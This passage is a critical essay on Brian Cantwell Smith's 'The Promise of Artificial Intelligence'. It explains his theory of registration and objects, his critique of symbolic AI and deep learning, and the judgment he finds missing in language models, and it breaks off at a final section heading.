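# Brian Cantwell Smith's The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment

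## The book and the theory of objects behind it

*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* is a short book by Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025), a computer scientist who became a philosopher. Smith argues that AI systems excel at one kind of thinking, reckoning, but lack another, judgment. By reckoning he means calculation and, more broadly, the handling of representations by a system that does not itself understand what they are about. Smith describes judgment in the abstract of his 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment* as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to its situation.

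Smith took reckoning seriously, and expected the rise of computing and AI to matter about as much as the Scientific Revolution. But he held that no approach to AI then in use or proposed would lead to what he called genuine intelligence, meaning intelligence that includes judgment. The chemist Joshua Schrier notes in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (2021) that Smith says several times that his arguments leave room for an artificial system with genuine intelligence.

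MIT Press published the 184-page book on 8 October 2019. Smith's faculty at the University of Toronto announced it as "a quick and accessible read", and that same month Smith made his case to general readers in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), so he evidently wanted an audience well beyond philosophy departments. Schrier found the book "engaging and conversational". But the blogger Lucy Keer, who had struggled through Smith's earlier book, wrote in Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) that this one was easier, though "still not exactly straightforward".

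Smith came to the subject through programming. His 1982 MIT dissertation introduced 3-LISP, a version of the programming language Lisp in which a running program could represent its own operation and act on that representation. From 1981 to 1996 he worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). According to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*, he began a lifelong friendship there with John Haugeland, the philosopher whose complaint that computers "don't give a damn" recurs in the 2019 book. Smith moved to Toronto in 2003 and held the Reid Hoffman Chair in Artificial Intelligence and the Human from 2018 until August 2025. He died on 6 September 2025.

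MIT Press published Smith's last book, *Computational Reflections*, in 2026. In a pre-publication draft, he returns to the problems he met while building 3-LISP and argues that computing always involves both mechanism and meaning. He thinks computer science needs new foundations because it has a theory of the mechanism but has never had a proper theory of the meaning.

The 2019 book divides the history of AI into two waves. First-wave AI, dominant until the 1980s, treated thinking as applying logical rules to symbols, each of which stood for a definite thing in the world. Programmers wrote the symbols and rules by hand. Haugeland named this approach "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. It could prove geometry theorems but could not find a cat in a photograph.

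Second-wave AI is machine learning, above all deep learning. Programmers now supply large numbers of examples instead of rules, and the system adjusts itself to find statistical patterns in them. Given millions of photographs, it can learn which arrangements of pixels indicate a cat, although no single pixel does.

A photograph of a cat contains only pixels, but people see a single, bounded animal that will still be the same animal tomorrow. Smith had already written a book about how this is possible.

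### What makes an object an object

*On the Origin of Objects* (MIT Press, 1996) asks what must be true of a system for it to take an object as an object. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for thirty years, wrote in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026) that the question at first makes "absolutely no sense". In an example of Smith's, someone looks out of a window and sees a tree. A pattern of electromagnetic radiation reaches the eye, and a leafy, barked surface faces the window. Smith wants to know why the person sees a tree rather than the radiation or the surface.

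The usual explanation starts with a world full of trees and a mind that contains representations of trees, then looks for the link between the two. Smith thinks this assumes most of what needs explaining. He calls the mistake the "inscription error", in which a theorist writes assumptions about what exists into a system, then reads them back as a discovery. The philosopher Josefa Toribio's *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (1999), the fullest critical review of the 1996 book, illustrates the error with AM, a celebrated early program that did mathematics. Douglas Lenat, who wrote AM, later conceded that it succeeded largely because of the mathematical knowledge already implicit in Lisp, the language he had written it in.

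Smith argues that physics cannot supply objects, even though it describes the world independently of what anyone thinks. It deals in forces, fields and positions, and nothing in its laws picks out a table as one thing. Smith therefore says that "there are no physical objects", a remark Toribio rightly calls less radical than it sounds. Smith accepts that there is something where the table is, but denies that physics by itself marks it off as an object. Toribio illustrates this with a comparison from Haugeland, in which studying the wood in a chess piece cannot show that the piece is a queen, because the game makes it one.

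Smith calls the drawing of such lines registration. To register something, he writes, is to "parse, make sense of as, find there to be". Registration resembles perception, but people can also register things that are not in front of them, and language communities and bodies of practice can register things too. Objects, properties and relations result from registration and are not already there for the registering system to find.

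Smith's background in computing shows here. In a comment on *The middle distance* (2019), Keer's earlier Drossbucket post on Smith, the programmer and writer David Chapman explained the point with the number zero. Lisp has more than one test for whether the whole number 0 and the decimal 0.0 are the same object, and the tests give different results. A single memory address may also exist both in main memory and on disk. The programming language treats the 0.0 stored there as one object, while the operating system, which has to keep track of both copies, treats it as two. A designer can usually ignore most of this, but 3-LISP had to represent its own workings, so Smith had to decide what the parts were. Chapman added that if the question of what counts as one object has no single answer for numbers, nobody should expect one for eggplants.

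Smith describes his position as a path between naive realism, which holds that the world comes already divided into objects and the mind copies the divisions, and pure constructivism, which holds that people create all the divisions. In his view, there is one real world, which resists some ways of dividing it, but there is no single correct way to divide it into objects. An object results from both the work of whoever registers it and the world's resistance. A programmer, for example, may count the zeros in several ways, each right for some purpose, but will get a bug by assuming the wrong kind of sameness. A summary on the blog New Savanna (2012) gives Smith's own labels for the two parts of this view, "metaphysical monism" for the one world and "ontological pluralism" for the many ways of describing it.

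Both halves of the theory matter for AI. If the world came already divided, programmers could in principle type a list of its parts into a machine, which is roughly what first-wave AI tried to do. But no description of the world could be wrong if the divisions were pure invention, so an intelligent system would have nothing to get right.

### The middle distance

Smith uses an idea he calls the middle distance to explain how registration gets started. In his view, one thing can represent another only if the two are neither locked together nor wholly cut off from each other.

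Smith's first example is an invented plant. In his telling, ordinary sunflowers turn to follow the sun and stop when it goes behind a tree, though he says this is partly myth. His "super-sunflower", which evolves among the redwoods of California, keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree a minute while the sun is out of sight. If a redwood hides the sun for forty minutes, the sun will have moved ten degrees by the time it reappears. The ordinary sunflower then points ten degrees behind it and has to catch up, while the super-sunflower already faces it, or nearly.

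For those forty minutes no sunlight steers the plant, but its movement still matches the sun's. Smith calls this "non-effective tracking", where "effective" means working through direct causal contact, and he regards it as "the forerunner of semantics", the first faint case of one thing being about another. Only the plant can maintain the match, since nothing it does affects the sun's path. The plant can also get it wrong. If it turned at a third of a degree a minute, it would overshoot by more than three degrees, and nothing would correct it until the sun came back.

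The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms. Keer observes that one could say the strip represents the temperature, but the word adds nothing, because the heat simply bends the metal. There is no separation between the strip and the heat for a representation to bridge.

Smith uses a more practical example to show that a representation can fail because it is too closely connected to what it represents, as well as too loosely. A computer stores a string of 32 ones and zeros with a short code that records how many ones the string contains, say nineteen. If a cosmic ray later flips one digit, the string will contain eighteen or twenty ones while the code still records nineteen, and the mismatch reveals the error. The check works only because the code does not change with the string. If it did, the two would always match and the error would go undetected.

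Representation requires a world loose enough for things to lose contact with one another. Because of what Smith calls the world's "flex or slop," people can play loud jazz in Helsinki without disturbing the Trappist monks of Montana. He imagines two worlds in which representation could never begin. One consists entirely of interlocking gears that all turn together, so nothing ever loses contact with anything else. In the other, particles drift through a void and never interact.

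Smith argues that the super-sunflower still falls well short of registering the sun as an object, because it makes up for the separation but does not exploit it. A subject proper, he says, must "push the relational stability out onto the world". Keer had trouble understanding this passage and asked for help. A reader who signs as "anders" replied with an example that Chapman also thought was right. Someone sees fish in a stream, walks home for a rod and a net, asks a friend to get the pan ready, and comes back to catch the fish. At home there is no fish to react to, so the errand makes sense only if there is a fish in the stream that stays a fish while nobody is looking. The angler's plans therefore depend on an object, whereas the sunflower's movement only happens to fit the sun.

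Toribio doubts that Smith has justified this account. Smith had promised to take nothing for granted, least of all the split between a subject that knows and an object that it knows. To avoid those words, he writes of "s-regions" and "o-regions", patches of the world that will later become subjects and objects. Toribio objects that the new terms still assume the division Smith set out to explain, because his account begins with one region tracking another. The objection looks sound against the book's largest ambition, to derive objects from next to nothing. It is much weaker against the claim that matters for AI. One can grant that some creatures already track parts of their surroundings and still hold that taking one of those parts as a lasting object is a further accomplishment that needs explaining.

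### How readers took it, and what the 2019 book keeps

Haugeland wrote that Smith "recreates our understanding of objects essentially from scratch", and he thought this changes everything. Haugeland was a close friend of Smith's, and few other readers have been so sure. Mitchell found the 1996 book "a bit impenetrable" and attributed this to not being a philosopher. Keer called it difficult and complained that the argument runs undivided through the whole book, with no summary of its general shape. Toribio, who is a philosopher, called the book "beautifully written" but also found the argument slow to extract, because the book has so many reversals, metaphors and redefined words.

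This complaint is about substance as well as style. Toribio ends unsure whether Smith has given a theory of how one thing comes to be about another, or only a list of conditions that such a theory would have to meet. Two decades later, Keer similarly could not tell, in either book, when Smith is sketching a definite mechanism and when he is leaving room for a future theory. They seem to be right. The super-sunflower is a mechanism that an engineer could build quickly, but for the step from the sunflower to the angler, Smith describes what has to be achieved but not how to achieve it.

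The 2019 book builds on that description. Elliott Hauser, in a review also titled *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, lists registration, objects and "ontological schemes" (the categories that a person or system uses to sort the world) among the ideas Smith carried over. Smith now uses these ideas to argue that AI research must not take objects for granted. Seeing the world as made up of separate, intelligible objects is, in a sentence that Mitchell quotes, "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs".

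Smith also returns to the middle distance, this time using a USB stick as the example instead of a sunflower. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, so the file goes to the wrong one. In the passage Keer reproduces, Smith argues that this is worse than an ordinary slip, because the computer cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick the user meant. A better sensor in the slot would not help, since there may be no physical difference within the computer's reach at the moment of copying. To tell the two apart, a system would have to keep track of the intended stick while out of contact with it, which Smith says is what representation is for.

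## Smith's criticism of symbolic AI and deep learning

First-wave programmers had to decide what the world contains before their programs could reason about it. Smith calls the world they assumed "formal" and describes it, in a passage Keer quotes on Drossbucket, as made of "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects exemplifying properties and standing in unambiguous relations". Mesoscale means roughly the size of everyday things. In such a world, a cup is a single object that is either on the table or not.

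The assumption is much older than computers. Smith traces it to Descartes and some kinds of philosophical realism, as Elliott Hauser notes in his review of the book. Descartes held that understanding must rest on "clear and distinct" ideas. Schrier adds Thomas Hobbes, who proposed in 1655 that reasoning is a form of calculation. First-wave AI tested these ideas in practice, and Smith thinks they failed.

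First-wave AI programs followed long chains of inference, while a brain runs enormous numbers of simple cells in parallel. The programs were also poor at perception, which some leading researchers thought unimportant. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell recounts that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of first-wave AI, argued in a talk that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. Douglas Hofstadter, Mitchell's doctoral adviser, heard the talk and believed the opposite. People also rely on background knowledge that they rarely notice and cannot fully spell out, so programmers could not give the programs a complete set of facts.

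Parallel hardware, better cameras and a larger store of facts might ease all these problems, but they would not help if the world does not come divided into the objects that the symbols are supposed to stand for. Smith considers this failure the most important, and he calls it "a blunt metaphysical fact" that the world is richer than any such scheme. He credits phenomenologists, who study experience as people live it, with noticing this richness before more logically minded philosophers did. But he warns against treating it as a feature of experience, because he thinks it belongs to the world.

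### The boiled kidney

Hauser illustrates the practical result with a medical program that recommends putting an infected kidney in boiling water. Boiling water does kill bacteria, but nothing in the program connects the kidney to a patient who has to survive the treatment. MYCIN, a real program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections, worked reasonably well because the doctors supplied the common sense.

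A programmer can add a rule against boiling organs, but the next mistake will need another rule. Hauser describes the outcome as a system patched with "ever more finely wrought rigidities". People had done all the registration, which means making sense of the world in terms of kidneys, infections and treatments, and the program received only the results.

Douglas Lenat, who had written AM, tried to supply the missing common sense by encoding a very large number of facts. His Cyc project began in 1984 and, after more than a thousand person-years of work, held over 24 million of them. Paul Taylor, who works on medical computing, describes in the London Review of Books (2021) how Cyc's designers proposed to represent Martin Luther's burning of a papal bull, the Pope's written decree against him. They had to distinguish the social event Luther's followers attended from the physical burning of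 the document, and the document from the papal authority Luther was rejecting. Taylor found the scheme "both insanely complicated and hopelessly inadequate".

Taylor also gives a medical example in which every step is reasonable. One standard terminology for medical records classes arteries as soft tissue, which makes sense if soft tissue is anything other than bone. An aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, therefore becomes a disorder of soft tissue, though no doctor would naturally describe it that way. Taylor takes from Smith the lesson that people cope with such contradictions because they know their ideas are imperfect.

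One possible remedy for the kidney program's thin connection to the world is to give the machine a body. Smith devotes a short chapter to the researchers who took this approach between the two waves. Their movement is called "4E" because it treats thinking as embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. On this view, a creature makes sense of its surroundings by acting in them, often with tools, rather than by building a complete model of them before deciding what to do. Some researchers built robots that crossed cluttered rooms without an internal map, by reacting to what their sensors detected.

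Keer reports that Smith considered this movement important but insufficient. It focused on a system's direct contact with its immediate environment, but much of what people think about lies beyond such contact. A robot that responds only to what its sensors can reach would miss the swapped USB stick just as the computer did. Smith adds that keeping track of the right stick depends on "a vast network of social practices". For instance, the stick may have a label, and its owner will complain if the file goes to someone else.

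### Counting the islands of Georgian Bay

Smith's best example of the deeper problem is Georgian Bay, an island-filled arm of Lake Huron in Ontario. He compares a map of the islands with an aerial photograph that also shows the terrain under the water. Each island on the map has an outline, so anyone who counts carefully will get the same number. In the photograph the rock slopes away beneath the surface, and it is hard to say where an island ends or exactly how many there are. Two humps of rock joined by a ridge just under the water could be one island or two. A boulder may be above water only in dry years.

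A surveyor could settle the number of islands with a rule, such as counting every rock of at least a hundred square metres that stays dry at the average water level. But a different rule would give a different number, and each rule leaves something out. The submerged ridge would not appear on the map, although a canoeist might care more about it than about either hump.

Philosophers usually call a question such as "how many islands are there?" vague. Smith thinks this label is "almost completely inappropriate" because it implies that the difficulty comes from a fuzzy word. The photograph is clear and contains more detail than the word "island" can capture, and the world contains more detail than the photograph.

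Smith also uses the bay to illustrate how concepts work. He asks whether an outcrop reaches "conceptual" height, as if concepts were the parts of the terrain above the water and a mass of unnamed detail lay below. He makes the same point in the abstract of his talk for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Effing the ineffable*, where he says that objects, properties and relations result from "coarse-graining", which means discarding fine detail to get a simpler description. He then asks what someone communicates by saying that they laughed, if the listener grins in response. Under the classical theory, the speaker communicates only that they have the property of having laughed, but Smith suspects that they communicate more.

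First-wave AI starts from a map, or a list of islands with their sizes and positions. A program can use the list to find the largest island or plan a short route around ten of them without making a logical error, but it cannot draw up the list, because somebody has to decide first what goes on it. In second-wave AI, a neural network can learn to outline the islands in a new photograph if people have outlined them in enough other photographs.

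### Why deep learning works

A neural network gives a weight to each piece of information it receives and adjusts these weights over many rounds until its output matches a target its designers chose. According to Schrier, a first-wave program takes many logical steps from a few definite facts, while a network takes relatively few steps but combines a huge number of variables, each only weakly related to the answer.

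Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that a photograph contains a thousand independent clues, and that each raises the odds that it shows a cat by one per cent. Together they multiply the odds by 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so real pixels are not independent. The network therefore has to learn which combinations matter, and this is much of what its layers do.

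Few of these combinations have names. A network can use a slight change of texture along an edge without having a concept of fur or ears, and in this sense it works below the level of concepts. Smith argues that this is why deep learning succeeded where first-wave AI failed. No one has to divide up the world for a network beforehand, so it can keep the detail that the division would throw away.

According to Taylor, Smith treats the contrast between the two waves as evidence that Descartes was wrong. The evidence is weaker than Smith suggests. There are exactly ten digits, yet neural networks learned to read handwritten ones better than programs with explicit rules for their shapes. Neural networks are also very good at chess, which has perfectly discrete pieces and squares. Learning from weak correlations can evidently work better than explicit rules even in a formal world, if the signals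 are noisy or the possibilities numerous. The example of Georgian Bay supports Smith's view better than the success of deep learning does. A sharper image makes a blurred digit easier to read, but a sharper photograph of the bay would reveal more small rocks and make the islands harder to count.

### Putting the labels back

A network may take in millions of details and then output a single word, such as "cat". A lender's system may combine thousands of facts about an applicant into one credit score. Hauser calls this step "conceptual collapse" and says that for Smith it repeats the central failure of first-wave AI. The network processes the photograph or loan application without ready-made categories, but its designers force the result into one at the end, so whoever reads the output doesn't see the details.

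The damage depends on how people use the classification. Filing a picture under "cat" in a photo library does little harm. But if a bank refuses every applicant below a certain score, people just above and just below the cutoff get opposite decisions, even though the network may have found almost no difference between them. Two applicants with the same score may also have received it for unrelated reasons. Hauser points out that nobody ever boiled a kidney because a computer recommended it, whereas institutions act on the outputs of second-wave systems every day, often automatically.

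Smith doubts "explainable AI", the effort to explain such systems' outputs in terms people can follow, for the same reason. A bank might tell an applicant that the system refused a loan because of "unstable income". But the network reached its result by combining thousands of weak correlations, most of which correspond to no ordinary concept. A readable explanation once again has to collapse them into a few familiar categories. A complete account of the calculation would avoid this, but nobody could read it. Hauser thinks the argument also casts doubt on purely technical remedies for biased algorithms.

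Smith's objection is convincing against the view that the stated reason fully describes what the network did, but less convincing against giving reasons at all. Even a rough explanation can tell an applicant that they were refused because of an unpaid debt, which lets them show that the debt belongs to someone else. People's explanations of their own decisions are also rough, and courts and employers still find them worth asking for.

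### Marcus and Davis draw the opposite lesson

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI* in 2019, the same year as Smith's book. They agreed with Smith that deep learning would not lead to real intelligence, but thought it lacked explicit knowledge and the ability to reason with that knowledge in symbols, which first-wave AI had tried to provide.

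Marcus and Davis drew their main evidence from language. One chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, examines a Google search tool that the news site Quartz had praised for answering any question "by reading thousands of books". Google had converted each sentence in 100,000 books into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings were close together. The tool converted a user's question in the same way and returned the twenty nearest sentences. Marcus and Davis argued that this was not reading. Taylor summarizes their general point as being that such systems learn statistics about language, but that understanding the word "car" also requires knowing something about cars.

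Smith could accept Marcus and Davis's criticism and still reject their solution. Using symbols for cars and drivers presupposes that something has already registered the world as containing cars and drivers, and Smith says AI has to explain that step. Marcus and Davis admitted that Cyc had not brought the advance its makers hoped for and that they did not know how to make symbolic reasoning work. They recommended thinking carefully about key concepts instead of assembling another large collection of facts. Taylor was unpersuaded, given the decades of failure. He saw a similar gap in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose diagrams of cause and effect support precise reasoning about smoking and cancer but assume that the variables are well defined.

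But Marcus and Davis make the good point that much of what people do with language, such as following a contract or checking a proof, needs definite objects that stay the same from one line to the next. Once the world has been divided into objects, someone still has to reason about them. Smith's examples tend to hide this need. Taylor observes that Smith's case works best for complex visual scenes.

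Events since 2019 have favoured learning as the way to build capable systems. Cyc's designers wanted a machine to recognise that "they" means the police in "the police arrested the protesters because they feared violence", but means the protesters if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Language models now handle such sentences easily, though nobody gave them a list of facts about police and protesters. Even Mitchell, who doubts that AI systems understand anything, wrote in 2026 that they had won gold medals in mathematics competitions and could produce complex code.

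Symbolic methods have come back in a narrower role. A language model can write a program or a formal proof and pass it to conventional software, which runs or checks it by strict rules. Marcus argued in 2025 that such combinations vindicate the hybrid approach he had long recommended. His argument has some merit, but the common sense in these systems comes from training, not from the carefully designed concepts that he and Davis called for.

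### A world already registered

Smith wrote his book before large language models became prominent. His main examples of second-wave AI start from pixels, whereas language models start from text. Mitchell argues that Smith's criticism is "excruciatingly true" of language models because they receive the world "on a silver platter". Anyone who writes that Georgian Bay has thousands of islands has already divided rock from water and decided what counts as an island, so a model that learns from the sentence never has to make those distinctions from a photograph.

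This gives language models something in common with each wave. They learn by combining weak correlations, as other neural networks do, but their material is human registrations, as Cyc's was. The main difference from Cyc is that Lenat's team tried to write one consistent set of categories, whereas a language model learns from millions of people who divided up the world for different purposes and often disagreed. It can pick up the canoeist's way of describing the bay as well as the surveyor's. This variety helps to explain why it does not break down as the kidney program did, and it is compatible with Mitchell's point about where the categories came from.

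At a symposium in Smith's memory, the AI and consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere sided with Mitchell. The University of Toronto Faculty of Information's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports him as saying that he thought language models fulfilled Smith's critique and did not see them "as outrunning" it.

Mitchell doubts that even a very large body of text is enough. She uses an example that a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues took from a Sesame Street book. Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, sorted into rooms such as "Things You Find On a Wall". When he thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell believes that AI still cannot deal reliably with this "everything else".

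Her claim that language models rest "entirely" on the achievements of human intelligence is too strong for current systems. Many also train on images, and some improve by trial and error on tasks where a program either runs or crashes, which doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. People still choose most of the images and set the tasks, so these systems still inherit a great deal from us. But inheriting categories doesn't by itself distinguish them from people, since children also learn the word "island" from others. A child can later paddle out, find two rocks where the map shows one island, and decide that the map is wrong.

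## What separates judgment from reckoning

In Smith's terms, a child who trusts the rocks over the map is deferring to the world. He thinks no existing computer can do this, and his distinction between reckoning and judgment depends largely on this ability.

The word "reckoning" goes back to Hobbes, who wrote that reason "is nothing but reckoning," a line Smith quotes in Scientific American. Smith extends the word to anything a system does that means something to people but not to the system. A calculator that adds up a restaurant bill is reckoning. The diners read 84.50 as money they owe, but nothing in the calculator connects the digits with money or dinner. A neural network that finds a tumour in an X-ray is also reckoning, in Smith's view, although its task is far harder. He uses the word to describe how a system relates to its subject matter, not how well it performs.

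Smith uses "judgment" in two senses. The first, in a passage that Keer quotes on Drossbucket, is the understanding that takes objects to be objects, distinguishes appearance from reality, and is "beholden to objects and bound by them". The second is the everyday sense, in which a manager who never thinks through the consequences of a decision lacks judgment. Smith compares this ability to phronesis, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom of seeing what a particular situation calls for.

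Someone can have judgment in the narrower sense without having it in the broader one. A skilled safecracker knows that the safe is a real thing, that he may be wrong about it, and that a mistake could send him to prison. He takes objects to be objects, but few people would call him wise. This ambiguity is probably one reason Keer felt "an unsteadiness" when she tried to work out what Smith meant. Smith presents judgment as a single ability that many cultures developed over thousands of years, but his case against machines relies mostly on the narrower meaning, and his advice about using them relies mostly on the broader one.

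### The stick in the drive

For Smith, a system with judgment must be "oriented toward the world itself", not just toward the representations it takes in. His example of the swapped USB stick shows how easily an observer can credit a computer with an orientation it lacks.

Suppose the original stick belongs to Maya. As long as it stays in slot A, the command and Maya's intention refer to the same object, so nothing reveals the difference between them. After the trickster's swap, Maya still means her own stick, which is in the trickster's pocket, but the command now applies to the trickster's stick. The computer copies the file and reports success, which is correct by the terms of the command.

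Many sticks carry serial numbers, and having the computer check them before copying would stop most tricksters. But a determined trickster could fake the number too. The computer would then be using a longer description, "the stick in slot A with this number", and the wrong stick would still satisfy it.

A good enough fake would fool Maya too, but if someone told her about the swap, she would understand that her file had gone to the wrong stick, even if she could not tell the two apart by looking. In the passage Keer quotes, Smith objects that the computer "has no resources with which to comprehend the situation as different".

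The computer therefore fails three of Smith's conditions. It is not directed at Maya's stick, it cannot distinguish the stick from a description that the stick fits, and it cannot defer to the stick when the description is wrong. Smith requires deference because a system that never gave the world priority over its representations could not treat any of them as mistaken. Hauser considers deference the source of judgment in Smith's account. This seems right, since most of the other conditions either make deference possible or explain why a system would defer.

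But the USB example doesn't address those other conditions. A delivery company's software can keep a record of a particular parcel while it is in a van, beyond the reach of any scanner, and raise an alarm if the parcel turns up at the wrong depot. People could disagree about whether this means the software distinguishes the parcel from its barcode. Even if it does, the software, unlike the customer, loses nothing when the parcel disappears.

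### The coffee cup that jumps

Smith also thinks that a system with judgment must distinguish what is actual from what is merely possible, and both from what is impossible. In Scientific American he imagines seeing his coffee cup leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it, and would suspect instead that he had blinked, that someone had knocked the desk, that an earthquake had started, or that he had drunk something other than coffee.

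Deferring to the world therefore sometimes means rejecting the evidence of one's own senses. Smith can do this because he takes the cup to belong to a single world that also contains the desk, the floor and his own eyes, and in which everything has to fit together. A cup that jumps by itself does not fit, so he takes the apparent jump as a sign that he has made a mistake, and looks for it.

Machines can already reject some implausible data. A car's navigation system, for example, may ignore a satellite reading that puts the car a mile from where it was a second ago. But the system applies a limit that engineers chose, and it does not check whether that limit is right. Smith wants a system to be able to check that too. The fault may lie in the whole way someone has registered the situation. If a surveyor's categories don't fit a submerged ridge, the categories have to change.

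Smith gives no method for deciding between these responses. Someone who always blamed their eyes would never learn anything surprising, while always changing their categories would soon lead them to believe that coffee can fly. He would probably answer that no method could settle every case. "There is no total world model", he writes, and no set of concepts that suits every purpose.

Smith uses the example of childcare, where a child left in charge might allow a catastrophe and then protest, "But I did everything you said!" The parents left out whatever mattered that day because no list of instructions could have covered everything. Smith suggests that people entrust children to adults because adults can notice what the instructions missed. Hauser sums up Smith's general point well when he says that rules may come out of a capacity for judgment but cannot embody it. The argument is persuasive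 against a machine that only follows explicit rules, but it applies less to one that learned from millions of examples, since nobody wrote those lessons down as a list either.

### Having something to lose

Smith thinks a system could meet all these conditions and still have no reason to keep meeting them. He therefore also requires real stakes, meaning threats to which the system itself is vulnerable.

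Schrier explains this through living things. An animal that misreads its surroundings may starve or get eaten, so its survival depends on its registrations. He suggests that a machine's problem may be less a lack of brains than that "it lacks a body to suffer the consequences". He also describes a dinner at which the main course might be cat. A program can label some pixels "cat", but refusing to apply the label because the animal would then be cooked is a very different act. Refusing while also knowing and caring that the host might take offence or go hungry is different again.

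But vulnerability alone can't be enough. A robot vacuum cleaner stops working when its battery runs out, and it usually gets back to its charger in time, yet hardly anyone thinks that running out matters to it. So Smith says that a system must also care about the difference between right and wrong. He writes, in a sentence Mitchell quotes from the book, "that difference must matter, to it". Otherwise the system's errors are errors only for the people who use it.

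The stake need not be bodily. A judge has to withdraw from cases in which she has something personal to gain or lose, but she still has a stake in deciding the others correctly. This helps to explain why Smith can call judgment "dispassionate" while insisting that it requires commitment. Mitchell takes "dispassionate" to mean fair, unbiased and open-minded, and quotes Smith's phrase for the combination, a "dispassionate passion". The judge sets aside her liking for one of the parties because she cares about justice.

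Smith thinks commitment and engagement with the world are part of reason itself, so a purely calculating system would lack part of what makes thought rational. He rejects the common picture in which reason calculates and emotion supplies all the motives. Keer was unsure about stretching the word "rationality" this far because she still wanted a term for formal, systematic thinking. "Reckoning" could cover some of that, but a mathematician who works through a proof and cares whether it is true is doing more than reckoning in Smith's sense.

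Smith's last condition is that an understander cannot take an object to be an object until it "takes itself to be a knower". The coffee cup example shows why. Two of the explanations that occur to Smith, that he blinked and that he was wrong about what he drank, are about himself. He could not consider them unless he understood himself as someone with a view of the cup that might differ from the actual cup.

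A language model can produce the sentence "I may be mistaken", so the words are poor evidence that a system meets this condition. Mitchell's own view is that today's chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires without having any, because there is no self for which anything is at stake. Smith's condition describes what a system would need to have, but it doesn't give her a way to check whether a system has it.

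### Haugeland's complaint

Smith dedicated the book to Haugeland and took a memorable phrase from him. In his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, Haugeland wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He meant this to explain why computers could not understand ordinary speech.

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on Haugeland's essay, goes through its examples. Some take only common sense to understand. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a listener has to know that "it" means the raincoat and not the bathtub. Others take more, such as the story of a friend of Haugeland's who kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled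 out the trembling rat, and passers-by applauded.

German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting simplicity or stupidity and others bashfulness. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating the woman's embarrassment. He also argued that only a being with a sense of itself that events can awkwardly compromise knows what embarrassment is. He called this dependence of understanding on a self "existential holism". He thought everyday language was full of such cases, so engineers could not postpone them.

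As a prediction about translation, this has not held up. Language models now handle stories like this one well, though few people would say that they feel embarrassment. They may have some sense of self after all, but a much simpler explanation is that a system can choose the right word without one, because the text it learns from contains many descriptions of embarrassed people.

Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends the remaining claim, which is about what understanding is, by contrasting two kinds of theory. An additive theory treats caring as something that could be added to a system that already understands. A transformative theory holds that caring changes what understanding is, so a system that doesn't care doesn't understand at all. Lemelin accepts the transformative theory and argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible.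 If that is right, a better translation would not count as progress toward understanding, which protects Haugeland's view from the evidence but also makes it very hard to test.

Haugeland drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people first encounter objects through projects that matter to them, rather than as detached observers of neutral things. A carpenter, for example, first encounters a hammer as something to use in his work. Heidegger called the condition underlying this involvement "care", and held that a person's own existence is always an issue for that person.

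Hubert Dreyfus, who taught Haugeland, had already used these ideas to criticise first-wave AI. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he suggested that detached, logical thought might depend on "lower" forms of intelligence that involve the whole body. He found it ironic that computers had so far done brilliantly at abstract logic, which people had thought uniquely human, but badly at recognising patterns, which animals do easily.

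Deep learning has since made pattern recognition one of the things computers do best, so they no longer differ from animals in the way Dreyfus described. Smith could keep the argument's general direction because he thinks what computers lack is commitment. On his account, a network may recognise a cat as reliably as a person does without being committed to there being a cat.

Haugeland anticipated this in his later work. In a review of *Giving a Damn*, a 2017 collection of essays on Haugeland edited by Zed Adams and Jacob Browning, Apaar Kumar summarizes Haugeland's idea of "existential commitment". People investigate things through shared practices that have standards, and each person freely commits to persevering with a practice while accepting that they may have to give it up. A physicist who keeps getting results that her theory forbids cannot ignore them. She has to find the error or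 eventually abandon the theory, and perhaps much of her life's work with it. Smith's response to the jumping coffee cup shows the same commitment in an everyday case.

Smith extends the argument in two directions. Haugeland used caring to explain why a machine misses the point of a story, whereas Smith uses it to explain how anything can take a cup to be a cup. He connects caring to his theory of registration, because a system that has to divide up the world for itself must also answer for how it does so. Smith also adds an ethical ideal of wisdom, justice and humanity that is hard to find in Heidegger. This second extension is less well supported, because a physicist may be fully committed to the truth about electrons and still treat her students badly. The commitment that makes it possible to take something as an object does not by itself make anyone good.

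In *Giving a Damn*, Rebecca Kukla found Haugeland's account of truth too individualistic, and Bennett Helm argued that truth requires a community whose members care about following and enforcing the norms for getting things right. Smith partly anticipates this when he makes Maya's hold on her stick depend on social practices. If Helm is right, a machine with judgment would have to care about the truth, and it and others would also have to be able to hold each other to account.

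### How far the claim reaches

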